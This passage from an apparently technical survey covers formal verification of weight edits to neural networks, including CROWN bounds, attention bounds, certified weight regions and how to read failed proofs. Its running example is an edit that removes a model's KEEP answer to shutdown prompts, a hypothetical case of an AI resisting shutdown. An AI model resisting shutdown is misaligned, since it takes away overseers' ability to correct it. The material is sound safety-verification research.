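More generally, if a neuron's input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. A poor choice of α can make a proof fail. For m(x) = 0.5x − ρ(x) − 0.1, again with x between −1 and 1, α = 0 gives an upper bound of 0.4, which is too high to prove the claim, while α = 0.5 gives −0.1, which proves it.

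In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces the last layer's neurons with lines, using the upper line where a neuron raises the margin and the lower line where it reduces it. It then does the same for the layer before, until the bound is a linear function a · x + b of the network's input. If each component of x can move by up to ε from a centre c, the bound is

a · c + b + ε × (the sum of the absolute components of a)

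This looks like the linear screen, but CROWN's linear bounds hold across the whole region, so the result needs no separate bound on a remainder term.

### Tighter bounds on attention

Attention is harder to bound than a single neuron because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If x and y each lie between 0 and 1, standard lower bounds on the product xy are 0 and x + y − 1. At x = y = 0.5, both bounds give 0, while the product is 0.25. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, combine such bounds using weights tuned for the particular claim. They tested this on language classifiers with up to three attention layers and noise on one token at a time. In more than 85% of cases they proved a larger radius than the earlier method could, but the gains were modest. On three-layer models that classify Yelp reviews,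 the average radius rose from 0.0103 to 0.0112, and a query could take 100 seconds instead of 21.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, tighten the bounds on the softmax step. Given a range for each attention score, they find the exact largest or smallest value of any weighted sum of the attention weights. They prove that this value always occurs when each score is at either the top or the bottom of its range. For K tokens, only K + 1 of the 2ᴷ combinations of these endpoints need checking.

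For example, suppose the exponentials of three scores each lie between 1 and 2, and we want to know how far the third attention weight can exceed the first. The third weight is at most 2/4 = 0.5 and the first is at least 1/5 = 0.2, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 0.3 on the difference. But those two extremes occur at different values of the second score. The true maximum is 0.25, when the exponentials are 1, 1 and 2.

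In one test, a small attention model told handwritten zeros from ones. With pixel noise of 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can do better from the score ranges alone, so further improvement requires other information, such as how the scores vary together. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) takes another approach and tightens the bounds on attention's dot products.

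### The certified radii

Uddin and colleagues certified a softmax transformer with two layers, four attention heads per layer and 64 numbers per token. They found no set of heads and neurons that they could ablate to remove skill A without harming skill B, so they blocked attention at selected positions instead. This reduced accuracy on skill A to chance and left accuracy on skill B at 100%.

CROWN proved removal for noise of up to 0.0091 in 448 dimensions, about nine times as many dimensions as the solver could handle. Because CROWN is incomplete, the true radius could be larger. Uddin and colleagues found an upper bound with an attack that uses gradients to search for noise that breaks the claim. The attack first succeeded at 0.03, so the true removal radius lies between 0.0091 and 0.03. The attack broke the two preservation claims at 0.05 and 0.1.

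| Network | Method | Noise dimensions | Removal proved up to | Preservation proved up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 16 hidden neurons | Solver | 2 | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 (0.0996 before the edit) |
| Three inputs, two hidden layers | Solver | 3 | at least 0.5 | 0.0742 (0.0938 before) |
| Threshold-gate transformer | Solver with hull relaxation | 48 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 (0.0344 before) |
| Transformer that adds modulo 5 | Solver | 40 | at least 0.05 | at least 0.002 |
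| Softmax transformer | CROWN | 448 | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

"At least" in the removal column means the search stopped there without finding a failure. A larger radius does not show that an edit is safer than one in another row, because the networks represent their inputs on different scales. As a check on the software, Uddin and colleagues ran both methods on the smallest network and got the same radii.

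An edit can pass a removal proof even though the output still depends on the information it should ignore. To measure this dependence, Uddin and colleagues gave the solver two copies of the edited network, with inputs that differed only in the forbidden information, and searched for the largest possible difference in output. Ablation cut this difference from 22 to less than 0.001 on a network that kept its two skills separate. On a network that mixed them, the removal proof also succeeded, but the difference fell only from 63 to 10, so the forbidden information could still change the output, though not enough to make it positive. On the threshold-gate transformer, the difference was exactly zero.

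### Ablation and steering

Uddin and colleagues also compared ablation with steering. For a network with one hidden layer, the two are related by a simple formula. Suppose steering pushes down every neuron in a circuit by an amount s, its strength. Then

output after steering = output after ablation + Σ w_j ρ(p_j − s)

where p_j is the input to neuron j before the edit, w_j is its weight into the output, and the sum runs over the circuit. The extra terms are whatever still gets through, and they vanish once s is at least as large as every p_j.

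If all the weights w_j are positive, pushing harder can only lower the output. If a weight is negative, pushing harder can bring the skill back. This happens in the small network from the first section, which has three neurons with constant inputs of 1, 2 and 3, weights of 4, −4 and 2, and an offset of −1.

| Strength | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output, including the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
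| 0 | 4 | −8 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

At strength 1, neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 cancels neuron 3. At strength 2, neuron 2 is also inactive, so nothing cancels neuron 3 and the skill returns. The skill is removed at strengths from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 2.5 upwards.

Steering can also damage skill B, the skill it should preserve. As long as no neuron switches on or off, skill B's output changes in proportion to the steering strength. If the output is 0.6 on some input and falls by 0.05 per unit of strength, it reaches zero at strength 12, and preservation fails on that input. If none of the steered neurons feeds skill B, its output doesn't change at any strength.

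The choice of steering vector matters more than the use of steering itself. Uddin and colleagues found that pushing down only the circuit's own neuron left skill B's radius unchanged, just as ablation did. They also tried a common kind of steering vector, the difference between the average activations on two kinds of input. Such a vector usually affects many neurons. On the network with separate skills, it reduced skill B's radius from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at strength 4 and to 0.0656 at strength 16. At higher strengths, preservation failed altogether.

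On the threshold-gate transformer, no tested steering strength both removed skill A and preserved skill B, though an untested strength might. The formula doesn't explain this result because it covers only one hidden layer, whereas a transformer processes the steered activations further. Results from the smaller networks suggest a likely cause. If both skills depend on the activations that the vector shifts, a push strong enough to silence skill A may also break skill B. Ablation avoided this by removing only skill A's circuit, although it also made skill B less robust.

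### How far the proofs reach

The solver reaches its limit at very small sizes. Uddin and colleagues gave it 300 seconds to prove that unedited threshold-gate transformers have skill A on all sequences.

| Numbers per token | Heads | Tokens | Without noise | With noise of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 32 s | 155 s |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 40 s | 230 s |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | relaxation too loose | relaxation too loose |
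| 12 | 1 | 6 | 31 s | out of time |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | 120 s | out of time |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | out of time | out of time |

The table shows how far the method is from handling a language model that people use. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, represents each token with 768 numbers and has 144 attention heads. Huang and colleagues say that exact methods do not yet scale even to BERT, a language model from 2018.

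The solver's proofs also apply to exact arithmetic, while the deployed program rounds. Uddin and colleagues constructed a claim whose margin was exactly zero. The solver proved it, but the program violated it by about 10⁻¹⁶ on roughly a quarter of the region, so Uddin and colleagues proved the threshold-gate results with a margin of 10⁻⁶. Verifiers based on bound propagation often round too. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved their theorems for real numbers but computed most of their results in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

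The certified noise on embeddings is also much smaller than a change of wording. In the softmax transformer, replacing one token with its nearest neighbour moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius, so a certificate for a ball around one prompt doesn't cover any other prompt. The solver's proof for the threshold-gate transformer covers every sequence directly, which is feasible only because the model is tiny.

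Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, prove claims about actual text for one-layer transformers. They fix part of the prompt and show that the model's next token stays the same for any remaining text up to a given length. The proof bounds how far any logit can move as the remaining text changes, then checks that the top token's lead is more than twice that bound. For example, if no logit can move by more than 0.4 and the top token leads by 1, no other token can overtake it.

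A second version of the method covers every reordering of a given string. If a model names its chosen option in words, such a proof could cover all answer orderings at once, but it would be harder to obtain because it would also have to cover every scrambled version of the text. The method extends to deeper models, though Stambler and colleagues say the bounds are then too loose to be useful.

A proof also needs an exact definition of the skill, which the STOP/KEEP margin provides by comparing two logits. The set of prompts is harder to define, because no program can reliably decide whether an arbitrary text describes a shutdown. A proof can cover a defined set, such as every way of filling in a template, but someone still has to judge whether that set captures the behaviour that matters.

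### Certificates for unedited models

Most formal work on the inner workings of transformers certifies unedited models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a list. They shortened the proofs by using an explanation of how the model works instead of checking every input. The main obstacle was that small unexplained errors accumulate. Others later applied the idea to modular addition and other group operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main barrier to extending it to larger models is that each proof must be written by hand.

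Later work certifies circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for small circuits whose output provably stays close to the full model's output throughout a region. Their proof also certifies an edit, because they ablate everything outside the circuit. Like BlockCert's bound on how far outputs move, this proof can't establish removal. On four sets of images, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed close to the model throughout the region. All of the proved circuits did, and they were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies that the choice of components stays the same under limited changes to the examples used to find the circuit.

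*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) certified a circuit that decides whether a closing quotation mark should be single or double, in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Somani first removed LayerNorm from the model, replaced the circuit's attention head with a short program and retrained only that head's output. The rebuilt circuit gave the right answer on all 1,280 listed prompts. Its decision also stayed the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each component of the final activations, and the smallest certified radius was 0.01515.

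A proof at this scale was possible because the noise enters after all the layers that are hard to bound. The logits are therefore linear in the noise, and the radius for each prompt is the margin divided by a sum of absolute weights. For example, if the right answer leads by a margin of 0.6 and the sum is 40, the radius is 0.015. The whole verification took 67 seconds.

Somani's results also show why a certified circuit is a poor guide to removing a skill from a model. The original search had selected two attention heads for this task, but switching both off before any program replaced them left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers (98%) correct, because the model had another way to reach the same answer.

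The largest pretrained language models with reported certificates of this kind appear to be two versions of GPT-2. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify which token an attention head attends to most when noise affects the whole input. Earlier researchers had classified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small as detecting repeated names. With noise of 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify one of these heads on all 60 test sentences and the other on only 1.7% of them.

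They also report certificates for the output of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and extend the method to GPT-2 medium (355 million). On the larger model, they certified 41.1% of cases, at about 45 minutes each, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases.

The results beyond the first layer are weaker than proofs. To handle many layers, Zhang and colleagues linearise them around the input and add an allowance for the remainder. They estimate this allowance by sampling and, for the full GPT-2 model, double it. Even the doubled estimate can be too small, just as a sampled smoothness constant can. They nevertheless describe all their certificates as sound, and a search over 450 combinations of input and noise level found no counterexample. They also derive a limit on the remainder that needs no sampling, but on a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times larger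 than the sampled estimate, which explains why they did not rely on it.

None of these GPT-2 results certifies that a skill has been removed. Uddin and colleagues say the natural next step is a certified safety edit to a small pretrained language model.

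## Can a whole family of weight changes be certified at once?

The proofs so far cover one finished edit over a range of inputs. An engineer can also fix the inputs and look for a region of weights in which every model meets the specification. A proof for that region covers every edit whose weights fall inside it, including edits nobody has made yet.

Certifying a whole family of changes at once is useful for models that change often. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that let developers plan updates to a medical model, but only if they can show beforehand that the updates are safe.

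### One linear output

Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of three inputs, (1, −2, 0.5), with weights 0.2, 0.25 and −0.2. The margin is 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.4, which is safe. Now let each weight move independently by up to δ = 0.1 in either direction. The permitted weights form a box with one side per weight. Moving a weight by 0.1 changes the margin by 0.1 times the size of its input, so the total change is at most

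0.1 × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.35

The margin therefore stays at or below −0.05 for every model in the box, which certifies all of them. If the margin had started at −0.3, raising the first and third weights by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 would bring it to 0.05, and the claim would be false. The claim would still hold for a smaller box, with δ up to 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086.

The box is a norm cap on the largest component of the edit. Certifying it is a stronger claim than in the linear screen because every edit within the cap must work, while the screen is a search for just one that does.

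A certificate for a region must hold for every set of weights in it, including the current weights if the region contains them. So if a model answers KEEP on a shutdown prompt, no region around its current weights can be certified as removing that answer. Such a region can still be certified as preserving something the model already does well, such as addition. An engineer could search that region for an edit that removes the KEEP answer and prove the removal separately. Certifying a second region, around the edited weights, could then show that later changes within it won't undo the removal.

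### Why the bounds loosen with depth

In a network with several layers, both the weights and the activations entering a layer are uncertain. Interval bound propagation gives each of them a centre and a half-width. If a layer's weights have centre W and half-width R, and its incoming activations have centre z and half-width r, the half-width of its output is

|W|r + R|z| + Rr

The first term carries forward uncertainty from earlier layers, the second adds the uncertainty in this layer's weights, and the third is the product of the two uncertainties. For a weight of 2 ± 0.1 and an activation of 3 ± 0.2, the half-width is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.72, so the output lies between 5.28 and 6.72. The true minimum is 1.9 × 2.8 = 5.32, so the lower bound is slightly loose. In return, the calculation takes little compute, at most four times as much as running the network normally, according to Elmecker-Plakolm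 and colleagues.

The looseness becomes serious with depth, because interval arithmetic does not track how the activations depend on one another. Take ten layers without ρ that each replace two values a and b with 0.6a + 0.8b and 0.8a − 0.6b. Every second layer restores the original a and b, so the tenth does too. If uncertain weights before these layers leave a and b uncertain by ±0.1, the true uncertainty at the end is still ±0.1. But interval arithmetic multiplies the half-width by 1.4 at every layer and gives ±2.9. If the final value were a margin centred on −1, every model in the box would be safe, but the bound would be too loose to prove it.

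Uncertainty in an early layer passes through more of these steps than uncertainty in a late one, so the early weights need very narrow intervals for the final bound to stay useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network the early layers can become effectively frozen, leaving only the last layers room to change.

CROWN's straight-line bounds keep track of some of these dependencies, and *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) extends them to interval weights. For each neuron, CROWN uses an upper or a lower line depending on the sign of the weight that follows it. If that weight's interval is −0.05 to 0.15, its sign is unknown, so this rule doesn't determine which line to use.

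An exact method would avoid this looseness, but it is unlikely to scale. A solver can handle each neuron with linear constraints when the weights are fixed, but the constraints become polynomial when the weights are uncertain, because unknown weights multiply unknown activations. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking a whole box of weights is then as hard as showing that a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. Narrowing the box doesn't remove the difficulty in the worst case. Even in networks without ρ, where every verification problem studied earlier is easy, finding a bad setting of the weights is as hard as deciding whether such a system has a solution.

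The theorem concerns the hardest networks, so particular networks may still be easy to check. Its proof also relies on some weights appearing in two places, as they do in convolutional layers. Wurm leaves open the case where each weight appears only once.

### Locally invariant domains

Researchers used interval bounds on weights for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution, before applying the bounds to continual learning. In continual learning, a network learns several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) introduced InterContiNet, a training method that gives each task a box of acceptable weights. Each new box lies inside the previous one, so the guarantee for the old task still holds after the network learns the new task.

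Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state the problem more generally. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region that contains the current weights and in which every model has an average error at or below a chosen limit. The current weights alone form such a domain if they meet the limit, but that domain permits no update, so the aim is to find the largest one.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to simple shapes because searching over regions of every shape is intractable. A box gives each weight its own interval. A zonotope can have slanted sides, so it can also represent weights that move together. Suppose the margin is w₁ − w₂ − 0.3 and both weights start at zero. A box can let each weight move by up to 0.15. Raising both weights by 1 is also safe, because the margin stays at −0.3, but a box that included this change would also include raising only w₁ by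 1, which is unsafe. A zonotope stretched along the diagonal can include the safe change and leave out the unsafe one. They mention zonotopes as an option but use boxes for the worked method and the certificates.

Their search widens the box by following gradients, with a penalty when the bound on the error exceeds the limit. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the right answer instead. A separate calculation then finds the accuracy guaranteed across the finished box, so a poor search can produce a small or useless box but not a false certificate.

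The guaranteed accuracy is the share of examples for which the lowest possible logit of the right answer is above the highest possible logit of every other answer. This can be pessimistic even for one linear layer, because each example can have a different worst model. Suppose two examples have margins of w + 0.05 and −w + 0.05, with w between −0.1 and 0.1. Either margin can fall to −0.05, so the method guarantees an accuracy of 0%. But no single w makes both negative, so the true minimum is 50%.

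Once the box exists, it is simple to enforce. If the interval for a weight runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and fine-tuning proposes 0.75, the projection sets the weight to 0.6, while a proposed value of 0.55 stays as it is. The guarantee then holds for any data or training method, even if someone chose the data to do harm. It doesn't cover performance on the new task, and the projection may undo the part of the update that the task needed. For a removal edit, the engineer has to recheck the margin after projection.

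### Data samples or all inputs?

The specification covers data samples, not every possible input. For those samples, the bound on average accuracy is deterministic and holds for every model in the box. To extend it to new data from the same distribution, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a statistical allowance based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. With N samples and a confidence of 1 − β, the allowance for accuracy is

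√( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

For 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, this margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a guaranteed accuracy of 90% on the samples becomes 86.1% on the distribution. The samples must be drawn independently and must not have been used to choose the box.

The guarantee covers average accuracy, so a model certified at 90% could still fail every shutdown prompt if those prompts made up less than a tenth of the data. An engineer could instead require zero errors on a finite list of shutdown prompts in both orderings. This would give a worst-case guarantee for every prompt on the list, but the box of certified weight changes would probably be much smaller.

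Covering a continuous region of inputs requires intervals for the weights and the inputs at the same time, as in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). In the example with one linear output, the weights alone could raise the margin from −0.4 to at most −0.05. If each input component can also move by 0.1, the margin can reach 0.005, so the same box of weights is no longer safe.

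### What the experiments covered

In one set of experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The network had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, all covered by the boxes. In the hardest version, the network had to recognise every digit seen so far without being told which pair an image came from. The method was competitive with approaches that offer no guarantee, and also gave a lower limit on accuracy under any later training that stays in the box.

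The largest box was not the most useful, because the search tended to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output while leaving little room to change the weights that mattered for the next task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore saved several boxes during the search and projected each update onto the box that suited it best.

In a test with two tasks, they also tried steering the search towards useful weights. Without guidance, accuracy on the second task was 20%. When they used some data from the second task to decide which weights to free, and froze 82.5% of the weights, accuracy rose to 73% on average, with large variation between runs. Without data from the second task, the best average was 39%. So a valid region can still leave too little room for the next update, especially when that update isn't known in advance.

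The extra computation was modest at this scale. Training on a pair of digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the safe region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

The experiments with language models were narrower. Five embedding models turned texts into lists of numbers, and a single linear layer used those numbers to detect hate speech. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained the layer on one dataset, computed a box for it, and then updated it on each of five other datasets. They did the same for sentiment analysis in several languages. The certificates guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the original task, and accuracy on the new tasks sometimes matched that of a baseline without guarantees.

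The embedding models stayed frozen, so the certificates cover changes to one linear layer, where interval bounds don't loosen as they would across many layers. The same is largely true of the tests on colour photographs, which changed only the classifier on top of a pretrained network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that their approach can in principle handle arbitrarily large models, but these experiments don't show that it gives useful bounds when a language model's own layers change.

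### Changes that leave every prediction alone

*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* certifies much larger families of changes, but only in the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into logits. A certificate lists the weights that may change. Each listed weight may independently switch sign, become zero or shrink to a smaller permitted value. The head stores its weights as low-precision codes, so the number of combinations is finite, but it is far too large to test each one.

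For each token, the proof adds up the most that each weight can move the token's logit. The largest permitted change to a weight c is switching its sign, which changes it by 2|c|, more than setting it to zero or shrinking it. Multiplying 2|c| by the largest absolute value of the matching activation gives the weight's largest effect on the logit. As with any output-layer edit, a rival can't overtake the winning token if the two tokens' totals add up to less than the winner's lead.

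The choice of region matters because the output is far more sensitive to some weights than to others. Suppose the winning answer leads by 1, and switching the sign of each of four weights can reduce this lead by up to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5. A Hamming ball of radius one contains every single-weight edit, including the fourth switch. That switch can change the answer, so the certificate fails for the whole ball. A coordinate cell allows changes only to a chosen list of weights, which can leave out the fourth. All eight combinations of the other three switches reduce the lead by at most 0.3, so the cell is safe even though it allows three changes at once.

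Testing the switches one at a time would not prove this. If a cell contained eleven weights that each reduced the lead by 0.1, every switch would be safe on its own, but all eleven together would reduce the lead by 1.1 and could change the answer.

The GPT-2 experiment replaced the model's output head with one whose weights can take only two values. A deterministic proof shows that none of the 2^50,623 possible combinations of sign changes to a set of 50,623 weights, about 0.13% of the head, changes the predicted next token on any of 23,735 fixed texts. The model with the replaced head predicted the wrong next token on 83% of those texts, so the certificate guarantees that its predictions stay the same without showing that they are accurate.

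The certificate also depends on numerical precision outside the edited weights. Language models store intermediate results from attention in a cache, and engineers often compress it to save memory. Compression changes the activations that reach the head, which can shrink the leads the proof relies on. Of the 50,623 weights, 38,783 remained safe to change under all five cache formats tested.

For two larger models, OLMoE-1B-7B and SmolLM2-1.7B, the claims about new text are statistical. The researchers constructed each cell from 512 sampled texts and fixed its definition before drawing 8,192 new texts from a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each new text, an exact, deterministic calculation checked whether any permitted combination could change any of the predictions being checked. Clopper–Pearson bounds were then used to generalize from these new texts to the whole collection.

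| Model and test | Weights that may change | Texts on which a change could matter | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one prediction per text | 50,623 | 0 of 23,735 (the full set) | none needed for this set |
| OLMoE, eight predictions | 27,550 | 4 and 6 of 8,192 | 0.217% and 0.260% |
| SmolLM2, eight predictions | 21,874 | 0 and 7 of 8,192 | 0.121% and 0.292% |
| SmolLM2, 32-token continuation | 32,768 | 26 of 8,192 | 0.630% |

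Paired figures are for two levels of cache compression, and the last row counts texts that failed at either level. The OLMoE bounds hold jointly with 98.3% confidence, those for the shorter SmolLM2 test with 99.2%, and those for the longer test with 95%.

Choosing weights by their effect on the prediction lead let the researchers certify a much larger family than ranking them by size multiplied by activation. In the longer SmolLM2 test, the largest family they found with a failure rate below 1% had 32,768 weights with the first method and 1,024 with the second. When both methods had to select 32,768 weights, the first failed on 26 texts and the second on 1,120. Even the larger family is only about 0.03% of the nonzero weights in SmolLM2's output head.

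Each bound covers every edit in the family, so it still holds if someone chooses the edit later. But it limits the failure rate only over texts like those sampled. Wikipedia articles contain few requests to shut down a process, so an edit could fail on every such request and still satisfy the bound.

These families are also unsuitable for removing a behaviour, because they are designed to leave predictions unchanged. They are more useful after a removal edit, when they could show which further changes, such as pruning or memory faults, would not alter the edited model's answers.

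### When the model is trained again

Further training changes the weights, so a certificate for a single edited model no longer applies, but a certificate for a region remains valid as long as the new weights stay inside it. This is easy to check when the region is a box, since each weight only has to lie in its interval. This check is much stronger than looking for traces of the old edit, a method that proved unreliable in the study by Glass and colleagues.

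If the weights leave the region, the certificate doesn't cover the new model, which may still be safe. The engineer then has to project the weights back into the region or verify the model again. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) speeds up re-verification by reusing the old proof. Verifiers often divide a problem into many cases, and the paper's method starts from the divisions that helped with the previous model. Black-box tests before an update can't replace this step, since *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that they cannot guarantee alignment afterward.

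When a model is updated for several tasks in a row, its weights can be kept within the intersection of the tasks' regions. If the first task allows a weight to lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.5 and 0.8, both guarantees hold between 0.5 and 0.6. This intersection can only shrink as tasks accumulate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues show that keeping some of the old data helps, because it lets them compute a new region around the latest weights for all the tasks together. In their tests, this greatly improved performance in the harder settings.

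An engineer could try to prove in advance which weights training can reach, instead of projecting every update. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tracks an interval for each weight throughout training, and these intervals cover every model that could result from a permitted set of changes to the training data. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) passes test inputs through this kind of region to bound the loss of every model in it. If the intervals at the end of training lie inside the region certified for an edit, the edit's certificate still holds. Bounding each weight separately takes less computation than using more complex shapes, but the intervals may be too wide to fit inside the certified region.

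Outsiders may also need to check whether a company's secret new weights are still in the region. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) addresses part of this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. These proofs can show that an update has a limited norm, a limited rank or only a few changed weights. They don't show how the model behaves, so the verifier still needs a separate certificate for the region. A small enough limit on the norm can keep every weight inside its interval, but a limit on rank or on the number of changed weights can't do this alone, because an update that meets either limit can still be arbitrarily large.

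## What does a failed screen establish?

Most screens test a sufficient condition. If an edit passes, the claim about it is true, but the claim may also be true of an edit that fails, because the condition can be stricter than necessary. One rule in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* certifies a set of weight changes only if every token's logit moves by less than half the winning token's lead. In the earlier example, the winner led by 1 and the changes could move its logit by 0.7 and a rival's by 0.2. The changes fail this rule because 0.7 is more than half the lead, even though the rival can't overtake the winner.

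A failure refutes the claim only if the method certifies every true claim. A complete solver that finishes does this and also supplies a counterexample. Bound propagation and statistical tests can fail to certify true claims, and the linear screen is exact only for the linear model. The conclusion an engineer can draw therefore depends on how the check failed.

| What happened | Justified conclusion | Tempting but false conclusion |
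|---|---|---|
| A replayed counterexample gives a positive margin | The edited model prefers the unwanted answer on this prompt in this ordering. | No edit can fix this prompt. |
| An upper bound on the margin is above zero | This method did not prove the edit safe. | The edit fails on some prompt. |
| The linear problem is infeasible, with dual weights as proof | No edit of this form within this cap works in the linear model. | No edit can remove the behaviour. |
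| A sound relaxation is infeasible | No edit of this form within this cap works on the real model. | No edit of any form or size works. |
| The solver times out | The claim is undecided after this much computation. | The claim is probably false. |
| A search finds no edit | This search did not find a suitable edit. | No suitable edit exists. |
| There are too few samples | Even a perfect result on this sample would not meet the standard. | The edit performed badly. |

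The only way to show that a particular edit fails on the real model is to replay a counterexample on that model and confirm the failure. Ruling out a whole family of edits requires proving that a sound relaxation is infeasible, and no other result is enough.

Loose bounds and timeouts both leave a claim undecided, but they call for different remedies. Uddin and colleagues found their relaxation too loose on the small eight-token transformer. Extra time wouldn't help there, but a tighter relaxation might. Their largest configuration ran out of time instead, and with noise on the embeddings it was still unfinished after 30 minutes. A faster solver might settle that claim either way.

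### Counterexamples that match no prompt

A relaxation covers more than the real cases, so the violation it returns may not be a real one. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) calls such an example spurious, because it is not a counterexample in the original model. In a language model, this can happen in two ways. The input may not be a prompt, like the mixtures of tokens in the hull relaxation. Or the input may be a real prompt, but the relaxation gives some neuron a value that the network never computes for that prompt.

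Take the margin 0.5x − ρ(x) − 0.1, which is negative for every x between −1 and 1. Suppose a relaxation requires only that the neuron's output, ρ(x), is at least zero. It then allows x = 1 with an output of 0, which gives a margin of 0.4. On the real network, the neuron outputs 1 at x = 1 and the margin is −0.6, so the counterexample is spurious.

If replaying the input gives a negative margin, that input is not a counterexample, but the claim remains undecided because another input may still violate it. A positive margin refutes the claim, however loose the relaxation that produced the input. An engineer can't replay a mixture of tokens as a prompt, but can try real prompts close to it, for example by choosing the token with the most weight at each position.

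The replay has to use the edited model, and preferably the software that will run it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some tools submitted counterexamples with outputs that were missing or differed from the network's own. The organisers discarded all the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

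### When a failure proves that no edit works

An infeasible relaxation proves that no allowed edit works on the real network if the relaxation includes every edit the engineer would allow and uses a lower bound for every margin. Let m_j(Δ) be the true margin in case j after the edit Δ, and let ℓ_j(Δ) be a lower bound on it. If every edit in the relaxed set has at least one positive ℓ_j(Δ), then every allowed edit has at least one positive true margin, so none of them works.

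These are lower bounds, which are required to prove that no edit works. A safety certificate instead uses an upper bound on each margin to prove that a finished edit works. If the verifier finds an upper bound above zero for every edit, it can't certify any of them, but some of them may still work.

The linear prediction m_j + g_j · Δ is neither an upper nor a lower bound. But if L limits the curvature of every margin within the cap ρ, the true margin is at least the prediction minus (L/2)ρ². The dual proof therefore carries over to the real network if

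Σ λ_j m_j − ρ ‖ Σ λ_j g_j ‖ − (L/2)ρ² > 0

In the two-ordering example with L = 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.058 at a cap of 0.9, which rules out every edit. At a cap of 1, it is −0.025, which does not rule out any. Without a proved L, an infeasible result from a linear screen applies only to the linear model.

When all the constraints are linear, a proof of infeasibility can be short. Suppose an edit has one component, x, removal requires 1 + 2x ≤ 0, and preservation requires −0.2 − x ≤ 0. Adding the first condition to twice the second cancels x and leaves 0.6 ≤ 0, which is false, so no x meets both. The multipliers 1 and 2 form a Farkas certificate, a set of nonnegative multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction.

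Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, designs a verifier around such certificates. The verifier searches for an input that violates a safety claim, so a proof of infeasibility supports the claim by showing that no counterexample exists. A feasibility screen searches for an edit, so the same kind of proof shows that no edit meets the constraints. A report of infeasibility is therefore ambiguous unless it states what the search was for.

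Even a valid impossibility proof covers only the stated edits, cap and requirements. If the model doesn't have to keep any other behaviour, an edit can always remove the target behaviour, for example by adding 1,000 to the STOP logit on every input. The unqualified claim that no edit can remove the behaviour is therefore false. A defensible claim specifies the edit family, the cap, the cases and the behaviour to preserve.

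### Following up a failure

The follow-up steps that take little compute come first, because they can make the later ones unnecessary. Replaying a counterexample is the first step because it takes a single run of the model.

If the counterexample is spurious, the next step is to tighten the bound. In the example above, we can also require the neuron's output to be at least x, which is true of the real network. The bound then falls from 0.4 to −0.1 and proves the claim.

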